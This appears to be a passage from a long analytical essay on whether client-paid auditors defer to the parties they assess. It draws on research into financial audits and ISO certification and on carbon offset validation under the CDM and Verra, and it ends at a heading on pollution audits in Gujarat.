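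### Reputation, liability and the evidence from practice

Some research on company audits has found that auditors are stricter with larger clients, which contradicts the simple prediction that they are most lenient with the clients whose business matters most to them. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies that might be in financial distress, local offices of audit firms were more likely to warn that their larger clients might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also reported smaller accruals, which are accounting entries for income and costs that have not yet become cash and which leave room to manipulate profits. The study attributes this strictness to auditors protecting their reputations. A large client's collapse may attract more attention and bigger lawsuits, so *L* can grow faster than *V*.

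In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) treats the same quasi-rents that tie an auditor to a client as a private safeguard of quality, provided that the auditor's income comes from many clients. The kosher and fire-safety certifiers described earlier fit this account, because people who would be harmed by a bad certificate were watching them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman accept that such incentives exist but doubt that they balance out exactly. The client is present and its displeasure is certain, whereas a lawsuit is distant and unlikely, and investors are strangers to the auditor. The United States increased the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but they argue that penalties work only on people who know they are biased. The participants in their first experiment had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a very large firm that shut down after a conviction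 for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned. On DeAngelo's reasoning, a firm of that size had an enormous collateral bond. Its collapse shows that a firm can lose the whole bond, and that the prospect of losing it doesn't always keep a firm out of trouble.

The experiments support the argument only up to a point. None of the participants faced punishment for fraud, as the authors acknowledge. In the second and third experiments, the agents advised their clients before giving an impartial view, whereas an assessor is supposed to be neutral from the start. Some may simply have wanted to stay consistent with what they had said in public. The first experiment is closer to real assessment, and its effect was smaller. Auditors working for the company still rejected its accounting 71% of the time. However, they had come from a disgraced firm and had signed a consent form headed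 "Auditor independence and bias", either of which could have made them more cautious. The result is stronger evidence that client-paid auditors cannot guarantee a credit's integrity than that they cannot judge independently at all.

Professionals can also resist pressure when they notice it. Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma* describes research in which auditors who felt that a client's pressure threatened their view of themselves as independent proposed larger corrections than auditors who felt less pressure. This is consistent with unconscious bias, which would do the most harm when the client is pleasant and asks for nothing. Estimating the size of the effect among working assessors requires field evidence, such as the experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

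Giles and Coglianese studied 95 projects that they selected because the projects were over-credited. Their data show that the failures involved many auditors, but not how common such failures are. Another critic, quoted by Accounting Today, says that much of the market now relies on ratings that place credits on a sliding scale of risk, so an auditor's yes or no matters less. That is a reason to worry less about the consequences of bias, but it isn't evidence that the auditor is unbiased. Buyers who consult a rating because they learn too little from the audit have in effect accepted Giles and Coglianese's main point.

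Unusually high audit fees are hard to interpret. They should go with poor audits if clients are buying leniency, but with good audits if the fees pay for more work. Researchers usually estimate what a client of a given size and complexity should pay and call the rest a "fee premium". *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) cites work by Doogar and colleagues showing that these premiums persist even when a client changes auditor. This suggests that they largely reflect costs of auditing that client which researchers can't observe, since a premium paid for one auditor's leniency would be less likely to persist after the change.

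Simunic and Stein's review of the early research found similarly mixed results on whether large, reputable firms charge more. A study of 397 American audits found that they did not, while one of 136 Australian companies found that they did, and later work suggested that the difference was mostly confined to very small companies. Simunic and Stein judged the wider set of tests "suggestive but inconclusive", partly because a fee depends on both the price of audit work and the amount done, and researchers see only the total. Even a clear result on fees would bear mainly on the economic mechanism, because the agents in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's second experiment favoured their clients even though they were paid a flat $9.

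## The case that auditors check documents, whoever pays them

Client payment may explain why assessors favour their clients, but it explains less well why they so seldom gather their own evidence. Some scholars of auditing attribute this habit to the nature of the work. An auditor mostly compares records with other records, and when it can't observe what a claim describes, it has nothing to check the client's figure against. On this view, an auditor paid by a neutral party would still accept the figure.

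### Making an organisation auditable

The accounting professor Michael Power made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power observed that audits had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control. But an auditor can't watch a hospital work all year, and may not be able to judge the work it does see, so it needs something it can examine in a few days. Organisations therefore produce written procedures, targets and internal controls, which are checks on their own work. The auditor examines these instead of the performance that outsiders care about.

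Suppose parents want to know whether a school teaches children to read. The auditor checks whether the school has a reading policy, trains its teachers in it and keeps notes of observed lessons. The result depends on these files, whatever the pupils learn, so a school with excellent teachers fails if its files are incomplete. An auditor that only wanted to please its clients would overlook the gaps, so the wish to keep a client can't fully explain the auditor's decision.

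The rules for auditors can also lead them to rely on documents. ISO 19011, the international guide to auditing management systems, tells auditors to accept as evidence only information that they can verify to some degree. *Quality management system auditing and ISO 19011* (Schröeder, de Vries and Veldkamp, 2025) quotes the passage in full. The rule is a sensible precaution against gossip and guesswork, but a signed training record is easier to verify than an auditor's impression that the staff didn't understand the training. The guide leaves auditors to judge how far to rely on less verifiable evidence, and a cautious auditor will prefer the record.

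Power's book interprets a broad social change but doesn't measure how often auditors miss poor performance. He has since reviewed the book's origins in what he calls a "self-critical account", *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022). Studies of auditors at work test his argument more directly.

### Audits of management systems

More than 1.5 million certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, were in effect when Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral (2019) wrote about them. The auditor examines the company's quality management system, the procedures it uses to set targets and to record and correct faults. The certificate covers that system and doesn't grade the product.

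Time limits what an auditor can do. *Exploring hospital certification processes from the certification body's perspective* reports observations of three ISO 9001 audits in hospitals. An audit of an entire hospital took about 22 hours over three days, and so did an audit of a single emergency department. In that time an auditor can establish whether a hospital has a procedure for reporting medication errors and whether staff have filled in the forms, but finding out how many errors went unreported would take much longer.

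An auditor who reads only documents can also miss procedures that employees record but don't follow. For *ISO 9000* (2003), the management scholar Olivier Boiral conducted almost 50 interviews about the ISO 9000 family of standards, to which ISO 9001 belongs. He interviewed managers and employees outside the workplace, where they could presumably speak more freely. Opinions varied widely, but many people criticised the system, and support for it was often superficial.

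In a thesis on ISO 9001 audits, Kuceja studied five cases and found that auditors arrived with a detailed idea of what they should find, whatever the company's business or aims. This fits Power's account, because an auditor who expects the same evidence everywhere is looking for what an audit needs, not for what the company might be getting wrong. Kuceja also found that auditors paid more attention to the results of a process than to how it ran, which is harder to reconcile with Power's description of attention moving away from results and towards systems. According to Schröeder and colleagues, Kuceja's cases also showed that the auditors did not always verify evidence methodically before accepting it.

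Schröeder and colleagues blame the standards as well as the auditors. ISO 19011 and the related certification standard list interviews, observation and document review among the possible ways to collect information, but neither explains how to use these methods or how much evidence is enough. Certification body managers interviewed for *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* filled the gap with different readings of ISO 19011, and their audit documents varied accordingly.

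These studies are small and describe a system in which the audited company normally pays the auditor. They make it plausible that auditors rely on paperwork for reasons other than the fee, but they can't show that the fee makes no difference.

### Verifying management's estimate piece by piece

Financial auditors can use better methods, including making a separate estimate themselves, so their habits are more revealing. In *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2014) asked 24 very experienced auditors how they audited complex estimates such as fair values (what an asset would sell for today) and impairments (write-downs of assets for lost value).

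The auditors overwhelmingly chose to audit the details of management's estimate, verifying its elements one at a time and seldom analysing it as a whole. They said this led auditors to miss cases where an estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with outside conditions, and to rely too heavily on valuation specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

An invented impairment test shows how a series of correct checks can miss a large error. A company's accounts value a chain of shops at 180 million. Management expects the chain to generate cash *C* of 10 million next year, growing at a rate *g* of 4% a year indefinitely, and discounts future cash at a rate *r* of 9%. The standard formula gives a value of

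*C* / (*r* − *g*) = 10 / (0.09 − 0.04) = 200 million.

This exceeds 180 million, so the company writes nothing off. The auditor traces the 10 million to an approved budget and the 4% to the chain's growth over the past five years. A specialist confirms that 9% is a normal rate for retailers, and the arithmetic is right. But the board has approved a plan to close a fifth of the shops, which is recorded in the minutes and not in the valuation file. If growth of 2% is more realistic, the chain is worth 10 / 0.07, or about 143 million, and the company should write off 37 million. An auditor making a separate forecast would have had to ask about future growth at the start, and would have been more likely to find the closures.

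Griffith and colleagues identify two root causes. Auditing standards and firms' own policies emphasise verifying management's model, and firms divide knowledge of the client and knowledge of valuation between auditors and specialists. They explain the first cause with institutional theory, which studies how organisations come to treat a practice as proper. Tracing each entry to a supporting document is a legitimate way to audit accounts with little uncertainty, such as a bank balance, but firms extended it to estimates, where it probably works less well. The way regulators inspect audits reinforces the convention, and firms are reluctant to abandon it without a clearly better method. Griffith and colleagues conclude that these conventions thwart auditors trying in good faith to be sceptical.

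The auditors' reliance on specialists is the hardest finding to explain by who pays them. Specialists don't pay auditors, yet auditors leave the critical assumptions to them much as they leave the model to management. Still, every interviewee worked in a profession paid by its clients. Verifying management's model also causes fewer arguments than presenting a rival figure, which may be one reason the convention has lasted. Interviews are a poor way to detect such a motive, because people don't usually notice their own self-serving bias.

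An experiment by Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), reported in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, gives some independent support. They prompted auditors into a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh a question openly before settling on an answer. These auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates. Since the prompt did not change who paid them, at least part of the problem must lie in how auditors approach the task.

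### Whether auditors challenge management more today

Standard-setters have since tried to change the approach. The IAASB approved its revised standard on estimates in June 2018, effective for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), the changes include a stronger "stand-back" step, in which the auditor evaluates all the evidence on an estimate, including evidence that contradicts it. In the shop example, the auditor could connect the minutes with the growth rate at this step, if somebody on the team has read the minutes.

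It is unclear whether practice has changed as much as the text. When the revised standard and a similar American one were new, a commentator named Harding told the Journal of Accountancy that the standards did not substantially change the approach to auditing estimates, though they better explained the need for a disciplined method. In the UK, the Brydon (2019) review concluded that audit was "not broken" but had "lost its way". It recommended that auditors sometimes go beyond the information in the directors' statements, which implies that they did so too rarely.

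Recent inspection results suggest that the weakness persists. According to a blog post by Ciferi, the UK regulator's 2025 review found more problems with estimates and judgements than with any other area at the largest firms, usually because auditors had not properly evaluated key assumptions or challenged management. The post reports a similar finding from a 2024 survey of audit regulators worldwide. This evidence is second-hand, and a ranking of the most common faults doesn't show whether they are becoming rarer. The IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) surveys people about the standard's perceived benefits and its effects. Their answers will show whether auditors believe they challenge management more, but not whether they find more errors.

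### Five kinds of claim

If auditors defer because of the nature of their work, how much they defer should depend heavily on the kind of claim, since an outsider can check some claims more fully than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can do before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Directly measurable | These bags hold 25 kg of cement | Weigh a random selection |
| Repeatable by calculation | Burning this much diesel released 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide | Redo the sum, then check the fuel quantity separately |
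| Estimate | This chain of shops is worth 200 million | Build another estimate and compare the ranges |
| Counterfactual | Without this project, the owner would have cleared the forest | Find similar forests that had no project |
| Prediction of future behaviour | Staff will keep following the safety procedure after the audit | Examine past conduct and present incentives |

When assessors defer on the first two kinds of claim, they do so by choice. An assessor that accepts the cement maker's weighing records, for example, could have done the weighing itself. Calculations carry a particular risk, because an assessor that finds the arithmetic correct may trust the total without ever having tested the inputs.

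An assessor can form its own view of an estimate but can't prove the client wrong. In the shop example, growth anywhere between 2% and 4% might be defensible, and that range alone covers values from 143 million to 200 million. The client can answer the assessor's figure with another reasonable one. The assessor needs more expertise and time to defend its own figure than to accept a documented estimate.

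Assessors are most likely to defer on counterfactuals and predictions, for different reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, so an assessor that accepts a false counterfactual may never learn of its mistake. Disputes over additionality in carbon markets are about counterfactuals of this kind. A predicted outcome can't be observed when the assessor signs either, but it can be checked later. If someone returns after a year and counts how many certified factories still follow the procedure, assessors can learn which signs of good conduct to trust. Without that follow-up, they have no more chance to learn from predictions than from counterfactuals.

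Most claims combine several kinds, and assessors tend to concentrate on the parts that are easiest to check. Suppose an assessor counts the stoves in a cookstove project to within 1% and confirms the arithmetic, but accepts a figure for firewood saved per stove that could be wrong by 40%. The total could then also be wrong by about 40%. Yet most pages in the audit file may concern the stove count, and a reader could easily mistake all those pages for assurance about the total.

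### What a neutral payer would leave unchanged

If payment causes the problem, assessors should judge all claims more accurately when a neutral fund pays them and they have no prospect of further work from the client. If the difficulty of checking causes it, they should improve only on the claims they can measure and go on accepting the client's figures for the rest.

Existing evidence of inflated certificates doesn't show whether auditors are biased or just unable to test the claims they receive. Assessed parties write those claims and have an incentive to overstate them. If developers claim 13,000 tonnes on average where the truth is 10,000, a neutral assessor that accepts what it can't test will approve 30% too much. The 95 over-credited projects that Giles and Coglianese collected are therefore consistent with both explanations. Showing that auditors do worst on ambiguous claims doesn't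 distinguish them either, because ambiguity makes claims harder to test and also gives self-serving bias more room.

Mistakes that hurt the client would make it easier to tell deference from favouritism, because a merely deferential auditor should miss them, while one that favours its client should catch them. Such mistakes may be rare, though, because clients look for them too.

The most direct test is to change who pays while keeping the kind of claim and the hours of work the same. The hours must stay the same because a neutral fund might also pay for more thorough audits, and the extra time could then explain any improvement. The claim also has to be hard to observe. If a neutral payer improves the accuracy of readings that anybody with an instrument could repeat, the result fits both explanations.

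### Penetration testers and measuring laboratories

Some assessors test the thing they are assessing even though the client pays them. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their computer systems, not just to read their security policies. Laboratories weigh, burn and dissolve what manufacturers send them. Anyone who argues that auditing by its nature leads to deference has to explain why these assessors check for themselves.

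Testing laboratories and penetration testers work mainly on claims in the first row of the table. A penetration tester either gets into the payroll system or doesn't, and a manager can't easily dispute the result once the tester produces the payroll file. Laboratories and penetration testers create their own evidence, so they depend less on the client's records. Laboratories also have agreed methods. Schröeder and colleagues point out that many international standards specify test methods in detail, while the instructions for management-system auditors are brief. A second laboratory can therefore repeat the test, so inventing a convenient result is risky.

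Incentives also play a part. A company that commissions a penetration test for its own use generally wants to know about its security flaws, because it both pays for the test and uses the result. A manufacturer that needs a pass before it can sell a product is paying for a result that others will use. Testing laboratories are therefore better evidence than penetration testers that assessors can be strict with a paying client when the claim is measurable.

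Both lose much of this advantage when somebody applies the result beyond what was tested. If a team fails to break into a system during a two-week test, that shows what one team could do in two weeks, but calling the system secure is a prediction about other attackers with more time. Similarly, a laboratory's result for one bag of cement applies to the rest of the shipment only if someone other than the manufacturer picked the bag.

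An assessor can sometimes observe what it would otherwise have to take on trust. To find out whether night staff will respond to a gas alarm, it could read the training records, or it could set off the alarm unannounced during a night shift and time the response. The drill produces evidence that the operator didn't write, though only about the crew on duty that night.

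## Whether carbon offset validators judge or defer

Auditors are likely to defer to developers on additionality, because they can't directly test whether a forest would have survived without carbon money. Carbon schemes publish many of their project documents and audit reports, so outsiders can examine how auditors handled such claims. These records show auditors correcting planted areas, tree measurements and formulas, sometimes by a large amount, but show much less testing of the developer's account of what would have happened without the project.

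### The UN's Clean Development Mechanism

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let developers in poorer countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell the credits to industrialised countries. By late 2007 it had more than 800 registered projects, and its market was worth several billion euros. An accredited validator checked each project's design document, and the UN's CDM Executive Board then decided whether to register the project.

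Schneider's report for the environmental group WWF, *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* (2007), examined 93 registered projects chosen at random. Developers mostly argued for additionality in three ways. A barrier analysis identifies an obstacle that would have stopped the project without credits, an investment analysis shows that another option would have paid better, and a common practice analysis looks at how widespread similar projects already are.

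Many of the barriers were weak. Some developers cited the risk of exchange rate changes, which affects many investments. Some said their own management could not run the project, and others wrote that it would go bankrupt without credits. Of the projects that used a barrier analysis, 43% neither provided nor mentioned evidence for the main barriers. About 30% of projects reported the result of an investment analysis but left out key information behind it. Developers who wanted credits for a period before validation had to show that they had seriously considered the CDM when they decided to invest, and only 36% did so.

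Validators had approved all of these projects. They may have tested the developers' claims against confidential figures that the public documents omit, but their validation reports should then describe what they saw. Schneider found that some reports contained hardly any information on whether or how the validator had examined an issue.

*Additionality determination of Indian CDM projects* (2007), from the University of Zurich, analysed 52 projects registered by May 2006. Nearly all tested additionality in some form, usually by citing barriers, but only half identified any alternative to the project and only a third included an investment analysis. The study examined 19 projects more closely, including how their validators had treated the additionality test, and reported that only a third of projects used independent data sources. For the rest, a validator who did not look beyond the project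 file could only check the developer's statements against one another.

Validators could check some of these counterfactual claims against facts about existing plants. In Schneider's sample, 14% of projects claimed to be the first of their kind, and some developers supported this claim by defining the technology so narrowly that many similar plants didn't count. Suppose a sugar mill says that its new power plant is the first of its kind in the state. A validator at step 1 or 2 of the scale described earlier confirms that the claim is in the file and that the file describes the plant consistently. At step 3, the validator obtains the state's list of power plants and finds nine others at sugar mills, all with a different type of boiler. The validator still has to judge whether the boiler matters, but now knows which plants the developer's definition excluded.

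Other arguments were inconsistent with their own figures. Schneider describes a project that would return 2% a year without credits and 3% with them, when investors needed 10%. A validator that only asks whether the project was unattractive without credits will approve it, because 2% is well below 10%. But 3% is also well below 10%, so if the developer is going ahead anyway, either the credits didn't decide the matter or the figures omit some other benefit. A validator can notice this without outside evidence if it is willing to ask what the figures imply.

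Schneider attributed the poor work to the market for validation. Competition had pushed prices so low that validators could spend very little time on each project. They had no detailed instructions on what to assess, and the threat of sanctions appeared weak. A validator that did less work could charge less and win more clients. This explanation combines the economic argument about client payment with the argument that auditors lack the means to check. It also accounts for some very simple failures that the second argument alone does not explain. In some cases, validators didn't check whether a project had started after 1 January 2000, as the rules required, even though checking a date doesn't require estimating what would have happened without the project.

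The Executive Board rejected a growing share of the projects that validators had approved, and the share varied considerably from one validator to another. More people were looking for faults over time, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that validators were getting worse. Individual Board members assessed projects in 2004 and 2005, a dedicated team joined them in 2006, and the UN climate secretariat began checking every project in 2007. But they were reviewing documents that a validator had already approved, so at least some of the faults could be found from the documents alone.

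Schneider estimated that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40% of registered projects, which were expected to produce about 20% of the credits. The estimate is based on how likely each type of project was to be additional, so it can't show how many individual validations were wrong. A later journal article, *Assessing the additionality of CDM projects* (Schneider, 2009), describes the barrier analysis as highly subjective and difficult to validate objectively. If that is right, a more diligent validator would have caught the missing evidence and the wrong start dates but would still have had trouble assessing many of the barriers.

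### Forest projects: measured trees and predicted clearing

A forest protection project earns credits for the clearing it prevents. The developer predicts how much forest would have disappeared without the project. This prediction is called the baseline, and developers often derive it from a reference area elsewhere. The developer also estimates how much carbon each hectare holds. An auditor can check the carbon estimate by measuring trees, but the accuracy of a baseline derived from a reference area depends on whether that area resembles the project.

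A hypothetical forest of 100,000 hectares shows how the baseline can matter much more than the carbon measurements. The developer bases the baseline on an area near a town, where people clear 2% of the forest each year, and so claims to save 2,000 hectares annually. At 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, the project would earn 600,000 credits a year. The auditor re-measures the trees, finds only 270 tonnes per hectare and cuts the claim to 540,000. But the project forest is remote, and without the project people would have cleared only 0.2% of it each year, or 200 hectares. The project should therefore receive 54,000 credits, a tenth of what it receives even after the auditor's well-founded correction.

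*Assessing audit impact and thoroughness of VCS forest carbon offset projects* (Foster, Wang and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies of how developers may have manipulated baselines. Seyller and colleagues (2016) and Van Kooten and colleagues (2015) looked at projects in Africa and Canada, where developers used densely populated reference areas close to markets to predict clearing in remote, thinly populated forests. An auditor could have compared population and road access in the reference area and the project forest without visiting either.

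Foster and colleagues then examined how much auditors changed the number of credits, using 70 forest projects that had passed validation and a first verification under Verra's main standard between December 2011 and July 2017. For each project, they compared the developer's original annual estimate with the number approved after the first verification.

| Type of project | Projects | Change from estimate to approval | Share of all approved credits |
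|---|---|---|---|
| Planting or restoring forest | 19 | −71% | 2% |
| Changing how a forest is managed | 11 | −21% | 3% |
| Preventing planned clearing | 9 | −3% | 16% |
| Preventing unplanned clearing | 31 | +5% | 79% |

Only the falls in the first two rows were statistically significant. They were large, but the projects in those rows produced about 5% of the credits. Across all 70 projects, the approved total was only 1% to 2% below the developers' estimates.

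The audit reports help explain the falls. In the Alto Huayabamba project in Peru, auditors' findings led to a smaller planted area, the removal of trees too short to count, and the use of a formula suited to a drier climate. In a Ghanaian project, re-measuring sample plots exposed errors. The estimate for the El Arriero plantation in Uruguay fell from 91,211 tonnes a year to 6,983 after the auditor's findings led to a more cautious calculation of soil carbon, based on an updated version of the rules. Developers paid these auditors too, so being paid by the client doesn't by itself stop an auditor from cutting an estimate sharply.

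The figures for projects against unplanned clearing rose instead. One project in Madagascar went from an estimated 87,919 tonnes a year to 407,503. The verification report attributed the increase to patrols protecting the forest better than expected and to faster clearing than predicted in the reference area. Both explanations may be true, but the developer's evidence for such changes comes from satellite images that are expensive to collect and analyse. Foster and colleagues suggest that this may shield the claims from the auditor's scrutiny. They also state that auditors comment on the developer's monitoring report at verification and don't calculate offsets independently, which keeps most of their work below step 4.

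Auditors did question these projects. Foster and colleagues counted the requests for correction or clarification that a developer must answer before a project can pass. The median was 35 for projects against unplanned clearing and 32 for planting projects, although credits fell sharply in only one of the two groups. Three auditing firms also disclosed their hours on 33 projects, and auditors generally spent longer on larger claims. But projects against unplanned clearing are so big that they received a median of only 0.004 hours per hectare, a tenth of the rate for planting projects. A 100,000-hectare project against unplanned clearing would get about 400 hours at its group's median rate.

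This comparison can mislead in both directions. Credits may fall because seedlings died or the developer planted less than it had promised, which a developer might report without an auditor. The sample also leaves out every project that failed its audit, where auditors would have had the greatest effect. And some estimates weren't real forecasts. In Zambia's Lower Zambezi project, the estimate and the approved figure are both 102,754 tonnes a year, but the project finished validation and verification on the same day, so the developer may already have known the result when it wrote the estimate. An unchanged total could also mean that the baseline was right. The evidence that auditors left inflated baselines alone is therefore weaker than the evidence that they cut what they can measure.

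### Which statements auditors tested

A reader can learn more by comparing an audit report with the developer's document than from any total. For each statement that affects the number of credits, the reader can check what the auditor compared it with. A question in the report shows that the auditor noticed something, but the reader also needs to know whether the developer answered with new evidence or with better wording.

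This comparison isn't always possible. Carbon Market Watch's *Lost in Documentation* (2024) looked up 140 projects that had already issued credits on four registries, and found no validation report for 14.3% of them and no design document for 7.9%. On Gold Standard, one of the four, it found no validation report for 28.6% of projects. Two American registries often include validation in the first verification report, which the study accepted as a substitute.

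Foster and colleagues' examples from audit reports fit on the four-step scale, as do two Indian projects that a reporter for Drilled examined.

| Statement | What stood behind it | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana: carbon in the sample plots | Re-measurement of the plots, which exposed errors | 3 |
| Peru: the formula for converting tree size into carbon | Comparison with the formula for the site's rainfall | 2 |
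| Uruguay: carbon in the soil | Comparison with the current version of the rules | 2 |
| Madagascar: faster clearing in the reference area | The developer's monitoring report and satellite analysis | 2 at most |
| India: 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs distributed | About 20 interviews, with locations given only as whole states | 1, or a very thin 3 |
| India: households agreed to use new cookstoves | Agreements from an earlier project by the same developer | 1 |

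Placing the six examples involves some guesswork, because short accounts of an audit rarely give the auditor's full method. None clearly reaches step 4. The check closest to independent evidence is the measurement of trees in a marked plot, which anyone can repeat.

The LED project shows why it matters how many people an auditor speaks to, and who chooses them. Even if the auditor had picked the 20 households at random and every one had its bulb, roughly 100,000 bulbs, or 14% of the total, could still have been missing. With that many missing, a random sample of 20 would include no household without its bulb about one time in twenty. If the developer supplied the names, the interviews are almost no evidence about the rest. Trishant Dev of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, told Drilled that developers don't seem to want anybody to reach these people independently.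 He called many of the reports "box-ticking exercises".

The developer hadn't yet handed out any of the cookstoves, so no user agreements existed for them. Its earlier agreements might support a prediction that new households would sign too, but they can't confirm that any had.

### Ninety-five over-credited projects

Giles and Coglianese (2025) examined whether the trouble is confined to a few careless firms, which the audit files of individual projects can't show. They looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves that either the registry or peer-reviewed research had identified as seriously over-credited. The projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had carried out at least one.

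The auditors that failed to spot the projects' flaws make up two thirds of Verra's auditors, counting those that did not work on these projects. Mongabay first reported that they were two thirds of the auditors that worked on the projects, and later corrected the sentence. According to Transparency International U.S., the researchers counted only auditors still active in December 2024, so the figure excludes firms that had left by then.

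Verra objected to the choice of projects. The researchers had picked 95 of 2,485 registered projects because they already knew that these overstated their credits. Verra also complained that the researchers had relied on other people's studies and news articles without reviewing the projects, and that those sources hadn't identified poor auditing as the problem. It disputed one of the studies behind the forest cases, by West and colleagues, citing its own technical review and criticism from the chief scientist of the company Space Intelligence.

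In replies that REDD-Monitor reprinted, Giles and Coglianese pointed out that they had never presented the sample as representative. They wanted to know whether the worst cases came from a few auditors or from many, so it makes sense that they started with those cases. This answers the complaint about sampling but doesn't settle the dispute over the forest studies. If some of those projects weren't over-credited, the number of auditors involved might be lower.

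Verra also objected that C-Quest Capital's cookstove projects involved alleged fraud by the company's former chief executive, and that the older forest rules needed updating. Giles and Coglianese replied that crime, mistakes and unwarranted assumptions may all have played a part, but that auditors signed off in every case. On the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast, Coglianese used the legal phrase *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". That is a fair answer to anyone who claims that an audit guarantees a credit, but it reveals much less about how the auditors worked. An auditor who accepted a survey unread, one who tested it and was deceived, and one who correctly applied a bad rule all count the same among the 21.

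Verra also gave a different count. According to its initial review, only four auditors handled most of the project validations with known issues, and those validations made up less than 4% of all the projects validated under its standard. The two counts are compatible. There were about three audits per project, and most must have been verifications, since a project normally goes through validation only once. Four firms could therefore have validated most of the projects while 17 others took part in the remaining audits. Verra's standard also requires projects to change auditor during successive verifications, as Foster and colleagues note, and that rule alone spreads a bad project's audits across several firms.

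The "less than 4%" figure is 95 projects out of 2,485, or 3.8%. It mostly reflects how many projects the researchers chose to study, and nobody has shown that the other 96% are sound, so it is not an error rate either.

### What 21 out of 33 can show

Suppose that each of the 95 projects had drawn one of the 33 auditors at random. The chance that any given auditor was never drawn is

(32/33)^95 ≈ 0.05,

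so about 31 of the 33 should appear. If all 305 audits had been separate random draws, every auditor would almost certainly have appeared. The actual 21 is well short of either number, which might suggest that a dozen auditors were doing something right.

But developers don't hire auditors at random, and some firms get far more work than others. If four firms had three quarters of the work and the other 29 shared the rest equally, 95 draws would produce about 20 different auditors, even if all the auditors were equally likely to approve an over-credited project. The auditors missing from the list might be stricter, or they might just have had few clients or worked on other kinds of project.

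So the count rules out one or two bad firms having caused all the problems. It can't show that auditors are equally lenient, or even that most are lenient, unless researchers also know how many projects each auditor examined. If one firm audited 400 projects, of which 20 are on the list, and another audited 10, of which 2 are on it, the first has ten times as many listed projects, but its rate is 5% and the other's is 20%. These rates would also need adjusting for project type, because an auditor that specialises in rice will look worse on a list with many rice projects.

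Researchers would also need to know how often each auditor rejects or reduces a claim. A firm with two over-credited projects on the list may have rejected 50 others. Transparency International U.S. has called for the disclosure of failed verifications, which would provide part of this information.

The study also can't separate client payment from other causes of failure, because developers chose and paid the auditors of all 95 projects. Giles and Coglianese rely on other research to link the failures to client payment, and describe their own data only as "consistent with" a structural problem.

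### Bad rules and bad audits

An over-credited project may have passed because the rules were generous, the auditor did poor work, or the developer supplied false data. If a second competent auditor would have approved the same number of credits for the project under the same rules, the rules are the main problem.

The rice projects are the clearest failure by auditors, because Verra itself acknowledged "real concerns" about the performance of certain auditors and suspended four firms involved in 37 rice projects. A registry defending its auditing system has little reason to invent such concerns. The admission establishes that the auditors did poor work, but Verra didn't explain what the four firms had failed to check, so it is unclear whether they deferred to the developers' documents or favoured the developers in some other way.

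C-Quest, a cookstove project developer, disclosed alleged misconduct in June 2024, and prosecutors brought charges. Verra considers it unfair to blame auditors for the developer's alleged crime. Fraud is a good excuse for an auditor that tested the evidence properly and was deceived by a good forgery, but a much weaker one for an auditor that never looked beyond the forger's documents. The auditor's signature alone doesn't show which happened. Verra also announced a new cookstove rule with stricter measurement, which it said would prevent similar problems. If that is right, the old rule probably left the developer too much control over the figures, and fraud wasn't the only problem.

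Four auditors approved the Kariba forest project, but their approvals may have been closer to one independent confirmation than four. Once a validator has approved a baseline, a later verifier mainly checks the monitoring data and may treat the baseline as settled. Rotating auditors then brings in new people without re-examining the baseline, which matters most. Verra attributes Kariba's problems to a "self-acknowledged bad actor" and to complex legal and governance issues, but 30-fold over-crediting also requires rules or auditors that allow it. Giles said on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast that most projects went wrong in their assumptions and judgements, where developers routinely chose whatever produced the most credits.

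Some of those choices were within the rules. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told Drilled that auditors aren't asked for an independent view on whether a developer's claims make sense. Where the rules are weak, he said, verification is "effectively window dressing", however well the auditor does the job. The rules for the Indian LED project, for example, may not have required the developer to say where the bulbs went.

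The line between the two kinds of failure has also moved. According to Giles, Verra has recently criticised auditors for missing problems that lay outside the written requirements. An auditor who took Verra's description of the job literally would have had no reason to look for them.

Large estimates of over-crediting combine excess credits that the rules allowed with those that auditors missed, so they can't be used to divide the blame between the two. Benedict Probst of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition led a 2024 review of 2,346 projects and nearly a billion tonnes of credits, and estimated that more than 84% of the credits did not reflect real reductions. Probst told Mongabay that fixing the audits would often still leave flawed methods for calculating credits.

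Better rules may also fail because auditors don't enforce them. Giles and Coglianese cited reviews that found little sign that tighter forest rules between 2011 and 2019 had made auditors more diligent. Verra answered that its new forest method dates only from 2023, and that no project using it had completed registration by July 2025. The method may remove much of the developer's freedom in setting baselines, but at that point nobody could know how auditors would apply it.

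## Whether changing who chooses and pays the assessor changes the findings

Some economists think that rules can make an assessor independent. They accept that an auditor has reasons to be lenient with a client who chooses and pays it, but think a regulator can change those reasons by picking the auditor itself, fixing the fee and repeating some of the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, argue for designing audit markets so that the auditor's main incentive is to tell the truth.

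Psychologists who study self-serving bias had reason to doubt new incentives, which might achieve little if auditors cannot help favouring their clients. Economists also had doubts about relying on pay alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. Their own experiment, in the Indian state of Gujarat, therefore changed how auditors got their work, how they were paid and how closely they were checked.

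### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the experiment

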